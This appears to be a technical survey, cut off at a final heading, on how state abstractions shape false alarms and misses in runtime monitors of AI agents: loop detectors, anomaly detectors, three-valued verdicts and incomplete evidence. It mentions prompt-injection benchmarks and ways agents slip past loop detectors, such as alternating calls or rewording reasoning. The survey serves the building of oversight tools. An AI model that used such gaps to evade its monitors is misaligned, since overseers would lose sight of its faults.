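# Choosing State Abstractions for Runtime Monitors of AI Agents

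## Agent traces, monitors and abstract states

A runtime monitor is a program that reads the record of another program's execution, usually while that program is running, and raises an alarm when the record indicates a fault. Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that studies these monitors, was first developed for conventional software. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in steps, calling tools such as a file editor, a terminal or a payment service.

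Many agent faults are not visible in any single step. An agent may repeat work, drift from the task, or combine calls that each look ordinary into a forbidden result. To catch such faults, a monitor has to compare one moment of a run with others in the same run or earlier runs, so it needs a rule for when two moments count as the same. This rule, called a state abstraction, largely determines which alarms are false and which faults the monitor misses.

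Repetition alone is common enough to matter. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) counted a run as looping if the agent repeated an earlier tool call with identical arguments and got the same observation. They tested six Qwen and Gemini models on CodeGym, a benchmark of tasks that take many tool calls. The models worked from summarised histories. On average, 59.5% of the looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of the runs without a loop. A loop is therefore at least a warning sign, but the gap does not measure how much damage looping does, because hard tasks may cause both the loops and the failures.

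### What a trace contains

A run is one execution of an agent on a task, and its trace is the recorded sequence of events. Papers differ on how much to record. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) defines the trace as the user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, leaving out the model's internal reasoning. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) uses a sequence of tool calls and their arguments. Its monitor intercepts each call before it executes.

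*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer format. At every tool call, its software records the tool, its arguments and its output, along with a snapshot of selected variables. The snapshot holds the goal (such as an issue number), checkpoint flags such as whether the tests have passed, and running statistics such as step counters, the size of the current code change and the number of exceptions so far. Everything recorded about the agent and its environment at one step makes up a concrete state. A trace is then a chain of concrete states c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, where a tool call leads from each state to the next. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports that such chains run to tens or hundreds of steps per task.

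### What a monitor can conclude from an unfinished run

A monitor that works during a run has only a prefix of the trace, the part up to the present step, and the prefix grows as the agent acts. A plain yes or no is therefore often premature. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, defined three verdicts for this situation. Given a property that a correct trace must have, the monitor returns

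- "violation" if no possible continuation of the prefix has the property;
- "satisfied" if every possible continuation has it;
- "not yet known" in all other cases.

One of their examples is a rule of the form "not p until init", which forbids a bad event p before an initialisation step. For a coding agent, the same form gives "no commit until the tests have passed". After an edit and a test run with three failures, the verdict is "not yet known". If the agent then commits, the verdict permanently becomes "violation". If the tests pass before any commit, the verdict permanently becomes "satisfied", because the rule covers only the time before the first pass.

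Bauer and colleagues showed how to translate a property of this kind automatically into a small machine that reads the trace one step at a time and reaches a conclusive verdict at the earliest step where one exists. The machine keeps only its current position, one of a fixed number, and does not store the trace. For a standard collection of specifications, nearly all the machines had fewer than 100 positions. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) still uses the three verdicts but considers only continuations that a model of the monitored system allows. Because there are fewer continuations to rule out, a monitor can sometimes reach a conclusive verdict sooner.

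This scheme is of limited help with an agent that is going in circles. For the property "at some point all tests pass", a monitor can return "satisfied" when the tests pass, but it can never return "violation", because the next edit could still work however many have failed. For some properties, the monitor can never return either verdict. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (Pinisetty, Antignac et al., 2018) gives the example "every request is acknowledged", where any prefix can be extended to satisfy the property or to violate it. A limit on the number of steps would make endless looping a violation, but only once the agent reached the limit. Any earlier alarm has to rest on evidence short of proof, so it can be wrong.

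### Why raw states do not recur

An agent stuck in a loop almost never returns to exactly the same concrete state, so checking for repeated states rarely detects the loop. The state includes the conversation so far, which gets longer with every step, and usually a step counter. Tool outputs also vary slightly. A test suite that fails in the same way twice may print "5 failed in 12.41s" and then "5 failed in 12.38s". *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that calls a larger language model when a small decision model repeats itself. Its comparison excludes the history and the step index because both "change even in a loop".

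A monitor that learns from earlier runs has the same problem. Cho and colleagues first arrange recorded runs in a prefix tree, where each distinct history is its own state. The tree reproduces every recorded run exactly, but its size grows with the total number of recorded steps. It is also of little use for a new run, because once the run departs from every recorded history, it has no matching state. They then merge all histories that end in the same kind of activity, such as a search or an edit, which leaves between 7 and 43 states for each of the twelve public datasets they used.

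Comparing very little doesn't work either, because repetition can be part of normal work. Cho and colleagues point out that a coding agent that is working well also cycles through searching, editing and executing, and Yu and colleagues note that a repeated action can be useful once the state has changed.

A repeated state is also limited evidence that an agent is stuck in a loop. In the full model of a finite system, a path that returns to an earlier state can repeat the same loop forever. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart warn in the journal version of their paper that this inference fails for observed runs, because the recorded states usually hold only certain variables of interest, and two states that look identical in the record may differ in something unrecorded. A language model's output is also partly random, so even a true return to an earlier state shows only that the agent could repeat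 itself.

### Abstraction functions

The remedy is to compare less than the whole state. An abstraction function α maps each concrete state c to an abstract state α(c) in a smaller set S. Each abstract state thus represents a group of concrete states that the monitor treats as the same. If α keeps only the number of failing tests, all states with five failures fall into one group, whatever the agent has edited and however long the tests took. Applying α to each state in a trace produces an abstract trace, in which states do recur. The signature that a loop detector compares from step to step serves as an abstract state, since it keeps only some of the information in each step.

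An abstraction α₁ is finer than α₂, and α₂ is coarser than α₁, if whenever α₁ puts two concrete states in the same group, α₂ does too. In symbols, α₁(c) = α₁(c′) implies α₂(c) = α₂(c′) for all c and c′. For example, the number of failing tests is finer than whether any test fails, and adding the name of the last edited file makes it finer still. The finest abstraction gives each concrete state its own group, and the coarsest puts all of them in one group.

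Many pairs of abstractions are not comparable. For example, an abstraction that keeps only the number of failing tests and one that keeps only the last edited file each separate moments that the other groups together. A monitor therefore can't be tuned along a single scale of detail, because it matters which distinctions the abstraction keeps as well as how many.

### Predicate abstraction

A common way to build α is to write down a list of predicates, yes-or-no questions about a concrete state. With n predicates p₁ to pₙ, the abstract state is the list of answers:

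α(c) = (p₁(c), p₂(c), …, pₙ(c)), where each entry is 1 for yes or 0 for no.

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to agents, adopting a method used in program verification since the 1990s. Suppose the questions for a coding agent are "did all tests pass in the latest test run?", "has the agent edited a file since then?" and "are there uncommitted changes?". An agent that has just seen its tests pass and has not yet committed its work is in the abstract state (1, 0, 1). A question about the past, such as "has the agent applied this patch before?", is also allowed if the record at that step includes the history needed to answer it.

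Since each question has two answers, n predicates give at most 2ⁿ abstract states. Lahiri and Bryant state this bound for programs in *Predicate Abstraction with Indexed Predicates*. Three predicates give at most 8 states, ten at most 1,024, and twenty at most just over a million. The actual number is often lower because some combinations of answers are impossible. For example, no state has both "no test fails" and "more than three tests fail". Graf and Saidi already allowed for these combinations in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS*, and Wang and colleagues also prune them. Adding a predicate makes the abstraction finer by splitting existing groups, or leaves it unchanged if the predicate is redundant.

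Even the exact verdicts of classical runtime verification depend on an abstraction of this kind. Bauer and colleagues first reduce each state to a set of basic properties that are true or false in it, and their monitors read only those properties. A verdict of "violation" is therefore only as reliable as those true-or-false values. If the script that extracts "tests passed" misreads the test output, the monitor's logic will not correct the error.

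For agents, some of the questions also cannot be answered with a definite yes or no. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe a rule against sending out proprietary information, where a classifier estimates the probability that each message contains any. It gives 0.45 for one message and 0.25 for the next. With a cut-off of 0.5, the monitor treats both messages as safe and allows the call, although the chance that at least one is sensitive may be well above one half. Lowering the cut-off would catch this case but also block more harmless calls. Their method keeps the probabilities and computes an upper bound on the risk for the whole run.

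### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is an alarm on a run without the fault the monitor is meant to detect. A miss is a run with that fault on which the monitor raises no alarm. Researchers usually report both as rates, with false alarms as a share of fault-free runs and misses as a share of faulty runs.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting data or moving money. They tested the rules by replaying recorded GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. The rules fired on 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%). They also fired on 36 of the 123 runs without an attack (29.3%), though because there were so few of these runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 22% to 38%. At these rates, if one run in a hundred contained a successful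 attack, the rules would raise about forty false alarms for every attack they caught.

Much of the problem came from information missing from the traces. AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals, so every rule could check only whether a call belonged to a risky class, and legitimate bank transfers were grouped with fraudulent ones. On the banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of the successful attacks but also fired on 79.2% of the ordinary runs. No choice of abstraction could have separated approved from unapproved transfers in these traces, because α can only use what the concrete state records. Where the traces showed the origin of a payee or recipient, rules that used this information were better at telling attacks from ordinary runs.

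Both terms depend on what the monitor's designer counts as the fault. In the *DeLoop* figures, about 40% of the looping runs still succeeded. An alarm on one of these runs is correct if the fault is repetition and false if the fault is eventual failure. The two rates also don't reflect timing. Kekatos and colleagues' rules caught 342 of the successful attacks only at the final harmful call. That is too late to steer the agent elsewhere, though a monitor that can block calls might still stop that call.

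### Three kinds of monitor and four example runs

Three kinds of monitor recur in what follows:

- A loop detector compares the signature of each step with those of earlier steps in the same run and raises an alarm when they repeat.
- A risk predictor, such as that of Wang and colleagues, estimates from the current abstract state how likely the run is to stay safe and raises an alarm when that probability falls below a threshold.
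- An anomaly detector, such as the one in *TriCEGAR*, learns from past runs how often each abstract state follows another and raises an alarm when the current run is too improbable.

We will compare abstractions using four invented runs. In each run, a coding agent starts from a repository with 5 failing tests and makes four rounds of editing the code and then running the tests. The test output includes the elapsed time, which differs slightly each time the tests run.

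| Run | What the agent edits | Failing tests after rounds 1 to 4 | Stuck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes progress on the failing tests | 5, 3, 1, 0 | No |
| B | Applies, reverts and reapplies one patch | 5, 5, 5, 5 | Yes |
| C | Makes a different cosmetic edit to the same file each round | 5, 5, 5, 5 | Yes |
| D | Carries out a refactor, editing a new file each round | 5, 5, 5, 0 | No |

The monitor should detect when an agent is stuck, meaning that further rounds of the same kind would bring it no closer to passing the tests. A good monitor would raise an alarm on B and C but not on A or D. All four traces contain the same sequence of tool names, and no concrete state occurs twice in any of them. In run D, the agent restructures code across several files, and the tests cannot pass until the last piece is in place. After three rounds, D has the same test results as B and C.

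## How merging and splitting states changes alarms

In most loop detectors, coarse abstractions cause false alarms and fine ones cause misses. For example, a detector that compares only the number of failing tests raises an alarm on run D, where the agent is doing useful work. If it also compares the exact text of each edit, it misses run C, where the agent is stuck. The effect is reversed for monitors that raise an alarm on unfamiliar behaviour, where coarse abstractions cause misses and fine ones cause false alarms. For monitors that check a stated property, the effect depends on what the monitor does when it can't determine whether the property holds.

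In what follows, β is an abstraction finer than α, so β(c) = β(c′) always implies α(c) = α(c′).

### Alarms on a repeated state

Take a loop detector that raises an alarm at step j if the current abstract state has already occurred in the run. Every alarm under β is also an alarm under α:

- An alarm under β at step j means that β(cᵢ) = β(cⱼ) for some earlier step i.
- Because β is finer, α(cᵢ) = α(cⱼ), so the detector also raises an alarm under α at step j.

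Coarsening can therefore add alarms but never remove them, so the false-alarm rate cannot fall, the miss rate cannot rise, and the first alarm in a run cannot come later.

In the first three rounds of run D, the agent edits parser.py, then lexer.py, then printer.py, and five tests fail each time. If β keeps the number of failing tests and the last edited file, the three states all differ and the detector raises no alarm. If α keeps only the number of failing tests, the second state repeats the first and the detector raises a false alarm. In run C, coarsening adds a correct alarm. The states never repeat if the abstraction includes the text of the edit, but they repeat in round 2 if it keeps only the file name and the test count.

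The same argument applies to detectors that wait for a third or fourth occurrence of an abstract state, or for a whole sequence of them to recur, because equal states stay equal after merging. It fails for a detector that raises an alarm only when a run leaves an abstract state and later returns to it. If a run goes from x to y and back to x, this detector raises an alarm when x and y are separate states. Once α merges them, the run never leaves its first state, so the detector no longer raises an alarm.

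### Alarms on a transition never seen before

An anomaly detector of the simplest kind stores every transition between abstract states that occurred in past runs. It raises an alarm when the current run makes a transition that is not in the store. Here the inclusion goes the other way:

- If the step from c to c′ is familiar under β, some past run contains a step from d to d′ with β(d) = β(c) and β(d′) = β(c′).
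- Then α(d) = α(c) and α(d′) = α(c′), so the step is familiar under α too.

Every transition that is new under α is therefore new under β, and refining adds alarms.

A coding agent's work can be in one of three states: uncommitted with passing tests, uncommitted with failing tests, or committed. In all past runs, the agent committed only when tests were passing. In a new run, it commits while tests are failing. If β keeps the three states separate, this transition is new and the detector correctly raises an alarm. If α records only whether the work is committed, the transition matches past runs and the detector misses the fault. Further refinement eventually produces false alarms. If the abstraction also records the last edited file, the detector will raise an alarm the first time the agent commits after editing a file that no past run touched, even if the work is good.

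If all states are merged into one, the loop detector raises an alarm at the second step of every run, and the anomaly detector never raises one. With raw concrete states, which almost never recur, the loop detector is almost always silent, and the anomaly detector raises an alarm at nearly every step.

More data, like a coarser abstraction, makes more transitions familiar to an anomaly detector and so removes alarms. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes a similar monitor for neural networks. It warns when the values in one of the network's layers fall outside a region built from the values of known inputs. False warnings occur only before that region has converged, and they indicate a need for more training data. An unfamiliar input whose values fall inside the region raises no warning, and more data cannot fix this because it only makes the region larger.

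Neither inclusion holds for monitors that compare an estimated probability with a threshold, such as risk predictors and the anomaly detector in *TriCEGAR*. Suppose a detector raises an alarm on any transition with a probability below 1%, and past runs contain 1,000 moments when an agent could have deployed its code. The agent deployed only with approval, and it deployed half the time when it had approval.

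- If 10 of the 1,000 moments had approval, the agent deployed 5 times. An abstraction that ignores approval gives deployment a probability of 0.5%, so the detector raises a false alarm on an approved deployment. Splitting the state by approval raises the probability to 50% and removes the alarm.
- If 500 of the moments had approval, the agent deployed 250 times. The merged state now gives deployment a probability of 25%, so the detector misses an unapproved deployment. Splitting the state lowers the probability of that step to zero and adds the alarm.

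The same split removes an alarm in one case and adds one in the other, so anyone using a probability threshold has to measure the effect of a split.

### Alarms on a stated property

A monitor that checks a stated property, such as "no commit until the tests have passed", reads only the abstract trace. The same abstract trace may correspond to many concrete traces, some of which may violate the property while others do not. The monitor can handle this ambiguity in two ways.

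A some-trace alarm fires when at least one concrete trace that maps to the abstract trace violates the property. It never misses a violation, because the actual run is always one of those concrete traces. It can raise a false alarm when the actual run satisfies the property but another of those traces violates it.

An all-trace alarm fires only when every concrete trace that maps to the abstract trace violates the property. The actual run is one of those traces, so there are no false alarms. However, the alarm misses a fault if the actual run violates the property but another of those traces satisfies it.

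Suppose the abstraction keeps only tool names, and the agent edits a file, runs the tests and commits. The tool names don't show whether the tests passed, so the some-trace alarm fires and the all-trace alarm does not. If the agent commits without running any tests, both alarms fire. If the abstraction also keeps the test result, the two alarms always agree.

Refinement helps both kinds of alarm. The concrete traces behind an abstract trace under β are a subset of those under α. A some-trace alarm therefore fires less often, losing only false alarms, and an all-trace alarm fires more often, gaining only correct ones. The two detectors above lack this guarantee, because the alarms that a split adds or removes can be correct or false.

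| The monitor raises an alarm when | Merging states | Splitting states |
|---|---|---|
| an abstract state repeats | adds alarms, correct or false | removes alarms, correct or false |
| a transition is new | removes alarms, correct or false | adds alarms, correct or false |
| some trace behind the record violates the property | adds false alarms | removes false alarms |
| every trace behind the record violates the property | removes correct alarms | adds correct alarms |

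The last two rows assume that the monitor can work out which concrete traces correspond to an abstract one, but it does not have to list them. *ETAS* (2026), a programming language for agent systems, avoids listing traces when checking a program before it runs. The compiler turns a rule about the agent's requests into a small state machine. One summary of the program covers many possible traces, so the compiler computes the set of positions that the machine could reach on any of them. If that set contains a violating position, some trace breaks the rule, and if it contains only violating positions, every trace does.

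Engineers in fault diagnosis, an older field, make the same distinction between faults that possibly occurred and faults that certainly occurred. Köhl, Dubslaff and Hermanns (2024) illustrate it in *Configuration Monitor Synthesis* with a coffee machine. After a request, the machine either dispenses coffee or develops one of two faults that the monitor cannot observe directly. A broken pump makes it accept further requests but ignore them, while a short circuit makes it stop accepting requests and start to burn. After one request and no coffee, either fault is possible but neither is certain. If the machine then accepts a second request before dispensing any coffee, the pump fault is certain.

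### Runs with the same abstract trace

If a faulty run and a harmless run have the same abstract trace, a monitor that reads only this trace cannot tell them apart. A deterministic monitor either raises an alarm on both runs, which is a false alarm on the harmless one, or on neither, which misses the fault. Randomising does not help, because a monitor that raises an alarm on this trace with probability p has probability p of a false alarm on the harmless run and probability 1 − p of missing the faulty one, and these always add up to 1.

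After three rounds, runs B, C and D have the same record of failing tests (5, 5, 5). A monitor with only this record must treat them alike at that point, whether it is a simple counter or a large language model. The records differ by the fourth round, but the agent in run D has already finished. This limit also sets a minimum number of errors on recorded runs. If 100 runs share an abstract trace and 10 of them are faulty, any fixed rule makes either 10 misses or 90 false alarms on that group. Making fewer than 10 errors requires a finer abstraction or a richer record.

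A similar limit applies to monitors that output a number. *Abstract Monitors for Quantitative Specifications* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2022) defines a monitor as a grouping of traces with one output for each group. If the output must always be within δ of the true value, two traces in the same group can have true values at most 2δ apart, because the same output must be within δ of both. For example, a monitor that estimates how many steps an agent has wasted, with an error of at most 2, cannot put a trace with 3 wasted steps in the same group as one with 8.

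### Incomplete evidence and the third verdict

Missing messages can make two runs look identical in the same way as a coarse abstraction. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, studied systems in which several nodes, such as robots or services, send their events to a central monitor. An adversary can drop, delay or reorder messages and can silence a node, but cannot forge or change an event. The paper defines three desirable qualities:

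- A monitor is sound if it never gives a full all-clear when a violation has occurred and never reports a violation when none has.
- It is decisive if it never answers "unknown".
- It is available if it answers by every deadline.

The main theorem is that no monitor can have all three. The proof compares two executions. Suppose a violation consists of a set of events from at least two nodes, and no smaller part of that set is a violation. In the first execution, all the events occur, but the adversary blocks the message that reports one of them. In the second, that event never occurs, and everything else is the same. The monitor receives identical messages in both. Without "unknown", it must output either "violation" or "no violation" at the deadline, and each answer is wrong in one of the two executions.

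The theorem depends on three assumptions. First, the evidence must come from more than one node, because a monitor on a single node could otherwise decide alone. Second, there must be no known limit on how late a message can arrive, because silence past that limit would be informative. Third, the monitor must face a deadline, because it could otherwise wait. The theorem is therefore relevant when several agents or services keep separate logs and a violation shows up only when the logs are combined. It does not apply directly to a single agent whose whole trace is recorded in one place, but a coarse abstraction can cause the same conflict even on a single machine. Waiting may not help in that case, because a detail that α discards, unlike a late message, is lost unless later steps reveal it.

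A sound monitor that always gives a verdict on time therefore needs at least three verdicts, including an "unknown" that it can give whether or not a violation has occurred. Unlike the "not yet known" of Bauer and colleagues, which reflects uncertainty about the rest of the run, this "unknown" can reflect uncertainty about what has already happened.

With a third verdict, a monitor of abstract traces can combine the some-trace and all-trace alarms. It reports "violation" if every trace consistent with the record violates the property, "no violation" if none does, and "unknown" if only some do. The "violation" and "no violation" verdicts are therefore always correct, and refining the abstraction reduces the number of "unknown" verdicts.

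### The cost of "unknown"

A monitor that can return "unknown" prevents an operator from mistaking missing evidence for good news. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues tested this on a simulated surveillance mission in which a language model planned the movements of four robots. They checked three rules that applied across the robots in a normal run, a run with one dropped message and a run with one jammed robot. There were nine violations to detect. Separate monitors on each robot wrongly gave an all-clear in all nine cases, because no single robot had all the evidence. A central monitor without an "unknown" verdict made this mistake in three cases, and a monitor with that verdict made it in none.

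The drawback was that the monitor often could not reach a verdict. In a test of different reporting policies, it returned "unknown" at 26 of 69 checks even when the robots reported every event. Two of the three runs contained a deliberate fault, so this rate is not an estimate for normal operation. When the robots reported only every second event, the monitor returned "unknown" at all 69 checks and never detected the violation. It was still sound, as any monitor that always returns "unknown" would be, but it was useless. A low rate of wrong verdicts therefore means little without the rate of "unknown" results.

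Leaving out a small but important piece of information can do more harm than leaving out a lot of less important information. Each robot also sent a short summary with the number of its latest event, so the monitor could detect gaps. The summary made up 24 of the 364 bytes that a robot sent in each time window. Without it, the monitor never returned "unknown", but it gave a false all-clear at 25 of 72 checks. An agent's trace could include a similar safeguard, such as consecutive step numbers, so that a monitor can distinguish "no approval was given" from "the approval record is missing".

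Somebody also has to decide what happens after each "unknown". If the operator always stops the agent, the monitor behaves like a some-trace alarm and the false alarms return as interruptions. If the operator always lets the agent continue, it behaves like an all-trace alarm and the misses return. The third verdict is worth having only if a better response is available, such as running the tests again, requesting the missing log or asking a person to look at the case. It can also cause delays. In a separate experiment, researchers destroyed a relay between the robots and the monitor. The monitor stayed sound by giving verdicts only for the period with complete evidence, and those verdicts were on average 4.3 time steps behind the mission.

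### Correct verdicts from imperfect records

*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) describes a monitor whose definite verdicts stay correct even when the record is ambiguous. The paper's example is a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste with a camera that sometimes cannot distinguish a cut from a rust stain. A standard monitor treats anything missing from the record as false, so if the rover does not report a cut, the monitor treats the barrel as uncut. The paper's monitor groups "cut" and "rust stain" together. It records the group as true if both are true and as false if both are false, and otherwise it records nothing.

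They prove that whenever this monitor returns "satisfied" or "violated", a monitor with perfect information would return the same verdict. The reverse does not hold, because this monitor may lack the information to give a definite verdict. It has four other verdicts for such cases. "Undefined" means that no continuation of the run can lead to a definite verdict, while the other three leave that possibility open. An operator can therefore tell whether waiting might resolve the case.

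Köhl and colleagues cover a wider range of imperfections. Given a model of the system, their method constructs a monitor that considers every trace that could have produced the record and returns the most specific verdict that covers them all. They prove this for events that the monitor cannot observe, observations that arrive up to a fixed number of steps late, and a limited number of consecutive losses. If the monitor has n positions, converting it into one that is in only one position at a time can require up to 2ⁿ positions. The guarantee depends on the system model. For an agent whose next step comes from a language model, a definite verdict could be wrong if the system model leaves out a possible behaviour.

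A monitor can also lose precision by forgetting how two values are related. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, give an example in which the sum of the last three readings of a processor's load must not exceed 15. The first reading is missing, but it must be between 1 and 5. The next three are 4, 5 and 7. One common abstraction stores only the lowest and highest possible sum:

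1. After the first three readings, the sum is between 10 and 14.
2. The monitor then adds the new reading, 7, and subtracts the first, which is between 1 and 5.
3. The result is between 12 and 20, so the monitor cannot tell whether the sum exceeds 15.

A symbolic monitor represents the missing reading as x and keeps it in the formula. The sum becomes x + 4 + 5 + 7 − x = 16, which is a definite violation. The interval abstraction treated the x it added and the x it subtracted as unrelated numbers. Keeping the relationship between them removed the resulting imprecision, which narrower intervals would only have reduced.

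The symbolic monitor's practical advantage over the interval monitor depended on the task. In a recording of 14 heartbeats, Kallwies and colleagues changed 20% of the values by up to 20%, and the symbolic monitor still found every beat correctly. The interval monitor reported many spurious beats even with 5% of the values changed. After a short gap in the data, the interval monitor could no longer track the heartbeats and never recovered. In car emission tests, the symbolic monitor's intermediate values were more precise, but the difference was too small to change the final verdicts.

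Symbolic monitoring can also require more and more memory, because each missing value may add a new symbol. Kallwies and colleagues proved that a fixed amount of memory is enough, without losing precision, if the specification uses only true-or-false values or only linear arithmetic. If it combines the two, no fixed amount is enough in general, and the monitor has to approximate.

### What additional memory can buy

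In *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring*, Henzinger and Saraç (2021) studied this general trade-off between precision and the resources a monitor uses. In one of their examples, a monitor tracks a server's longest response time exactly with two counters, one for the current wait and one for the longest wait so far. If two types of request can be pending at once, the monitor needs four counters. With three, it can store both maximums but time only one request at a time, so it may underestimate the longest wait for the other type. A monitor with a fixed number of states and no counters can count only up to some limit, and one additional state raises that limit by one.

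They also proved that for some properties this process never ends. One such property requires that, at every point in a stream of numbered events, event 1 has occurred at least as often as event 2, event 2 at least as often as event 3, and so on for all numbers. Each comparison needs its own counter, so no finite number of counters is enough to find every violation. For any approximate monitor with k counters, there is a more precise one with k + 1.

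Here, one monitor is "more precise" than another if it is at least as close to the true value on every trace and strictly closer on at least one, even if that trace never occurs in practice. The theorem guarantees only that some monitor with an additional counter is more precise, and adding a counter for the wrong quantity does not improve precision.

A monitor can use much less memory if a small error is acceptable. Henzinger and colleagues consider a score that is 1 when no request is pending and λⁿ when one has been pending for n steps, where λ is between 0 and 1. An exact monitor needs infinitely many states, because each step of waiting changes the score. If an error of up to λ is acceptable, two states are enough, one that outputs 1 when no request is pending and one that outputs 0 when a request is pending. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) gives a general condition under which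 a monitor with finitely many states can stay within a chosen error.

When a monitor is allowed to make errors, there may be no single best way to merge its states. Henzinger and colleagues proved that every specification has exactly one smallest exact monitor but can have several smallest approximate ones. In a simplified version of their example, three traces have the true values 3, 5 and 7, and the monitor may be off by 1. It can merge the first two and output 4, or merge the last two and output 6, but it cannot merge all three. Either merge removes one state. They also showed that merging states of the exact monitor does not always produce the smallest approximate one, so a designer who starts with a detailed abstraction and merges states step by step may never reach it.

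## Detecting loops: when two steps count as the same

The designer of a loop detector must decide which parts of a step to compare, how far back to look and how many repeats to allow. Comparing steps in more detail produces fewer matches, which reduces false alarms on useful repetition but misses more loops that vary slightly. The other two decisions involve the same tradeoff. Detectors in use differ widely on all three.

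### Signatures in use

The coarsest signature is the tool's name. A coding agent calls the same editor and the same test command throughout its work, so this signature matches constantly. It suits actions with no arguments worth comparing, such as waiting.

Many detectors also compare the arguments. Vstorm's *Stuck Loop Detection*, the documentation of a detector for Python agents, describes an alarm that is triggered when an agent makes the same call with the same arguments several times in a row, three in its example. Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent for the terminal, requires five. Both counts restart when the agent makes a different call, so an agent that alternates between two calls never triggers either rule. The detector in *Tool Loop Detection* counts identical calls within a time window, even if other calls come between them. None of these three rules uses what the tool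 returned.

Chen and colleagues include the result. In *DeLoop*, the signature of step t is

xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ),

where aₜ is the tool call, oₜ is its output, and κ removes differences in whitespace and argument order. Step t is a loop if xₜ = xᵢ for some earlier step i. A single match anywhere in the run is enough, but the two outputs must be identical byte for byte.

Comparing outputs as well as calls makes a large difference. When Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, worked on CodeGym from summarised histories, 29.9% of its repeated calls returned something new. A detector that compared only the calls would have counted all of these as loops. Normalising the calls by ignoring whitespace and argument order mattered much less. When Chen and colleagues collected loops as training examples, they found 9,294 by comparing calls as exact strings and 9,403 by comparing normalised calls.

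OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, allows more repetition. Its detector raises an alarm when the same action returns the same observation four times in a row, or three times if each attempt ends in an error. It also raises an alarm when the agent alternates between two action-observation pairs for six steps or keeps sending itself the same message. According to the OpenHands documentation, two actions match if they have the same tool name, content and "thought", the reasoning the model wrote before the call. An agent that rewords its reasoning before each identical command therefore avoids the alarm.

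Agents that operate a desktop through screenshots and mouse clicks pose a different problem, because two clicks on the same button may land on slightly different points. Lee and Choi (2026), in *CANDID*, group nearby points together. Before each action, their detector compares the proposed action with the last five and checks five conditions:

- The window contains at least two actions of the same type, with targets within 80 coordinate units of the new target.
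- The new action is a scroll or a wait, and the window contains at least two more of the same type.
- The new action types text or presses keys, and the window contains exactly the same input at least twice.
- The model's last two responses were identical, and the window contains at least one action of the same type as the new one.
- The latest actions, taken from a longer window of eight, end in a repeated pattern of two to four actions.

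If any condition holds, the software prompts the model that controls the desktop to check whether it is stuck. The prompt contains the task, the current screenshot, the recent steps and the proposed action, but Lee and Choi leave out the result of the rule check so that it doesn't bias the answer. If the model confirms a loop, the software samples four alternative actions, discards those that match the repeated pattern and executes one of the rest. If none is left, it executes the original action.

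*TIDE* (2026), a method for analysing recorded runs, compares states of the environment. It defines a cycle as a stretch of a run that starts and ends in the same state, with no other state repeated. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of one step. A cycle counts as a loop only if it immediately repeats the previous cycle, with the same states and the same actions, so a single return to a state does not count. The loop ratio is the share of all actions that belong to loops. If an agent on a grid moves left, right, left and right, the second pair of moves repeats the first, so the loop ratio is 2/4.

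For text environments, *TIDE* counts two states as the same only if they match exactly. For screenshots, it uses an image-recognition model to convert each one into a list of numbers, and counts two screens as the same if their similarity reaches 0.999. On FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes, 32.0% of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's actions were in loops, while none of DeepSeek-R1's were. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model trained to operate graphical interfaces, had 44.8% of its actions in loops on a set of Android phone tasks.

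### Four signatures on the example runs

The table gives the round of the first alarm for each of four signatures on the invented runs A to D. The detector compares signatures at the end of each round, just after the agent has run the tests.

| Signature and rule | A (progress) | B (same patch) | C (cosmetic edits) | D (refactor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name, third use | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Test command and exact output, first repeat | none | none | none | none |
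| Test command and output without the elapsed time, first repeat | none | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Contents of all files and number of failing tests, first repeat | none | 3 | none | none |

No row has alarms on exactly B and C, the two stuck runs. Removing the elapsed time from the output catches both but also produces a false alarm on D. Adding the file contents removes that false alarm but misses C, because each cosmetic edit produces a new version of the file. Using the name of the last edited file instead of the contents would catch C without the false alarm on D.

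Changing the number of repeats needed to raise an alarm is not a reliable substitute. If the detector in the third row waited for a fourth occurrence, it would raise alarms on B and C and not on D, but only because D finishes in its fourth round. If the refactor involved one more file, the false alarm would return. Waiting for a fourth occurrence would also let the agent in B and C waste four rounds before the alarm.

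The result also depends on what counts as a step. If the detector in the second row checked edits as well as tests, it could catch B in round 3, when the agent applies the same patch again, provided the editing tool returned the same message both times. The choice of step also matters for *TIDE*'s definition. Suppose the state consists of the repository's files and the agent in B reverts the patch again in round 4. If each round is one step, the agent has applied and reverted the patch twice in succession, which is a loop. If the test run is a separate step, it forms a one-step cycle inside the longer one, because it leaves the files unchanged. The definition excludes cycles that contain other cycles, so the longer cycle no longer counts as a loop.

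CLFutureX, a contributor to OpenHands, pointed out a fault of this kind in the project's loop detector, which was designed for one action per model reply. When a model issued several actions in one reply, the detector could not pair actions with observations correctly and missed loops. CLFutureX proposed grouping all the actions and observations from each reply and comparing the groups.

### Exact repeats and failure

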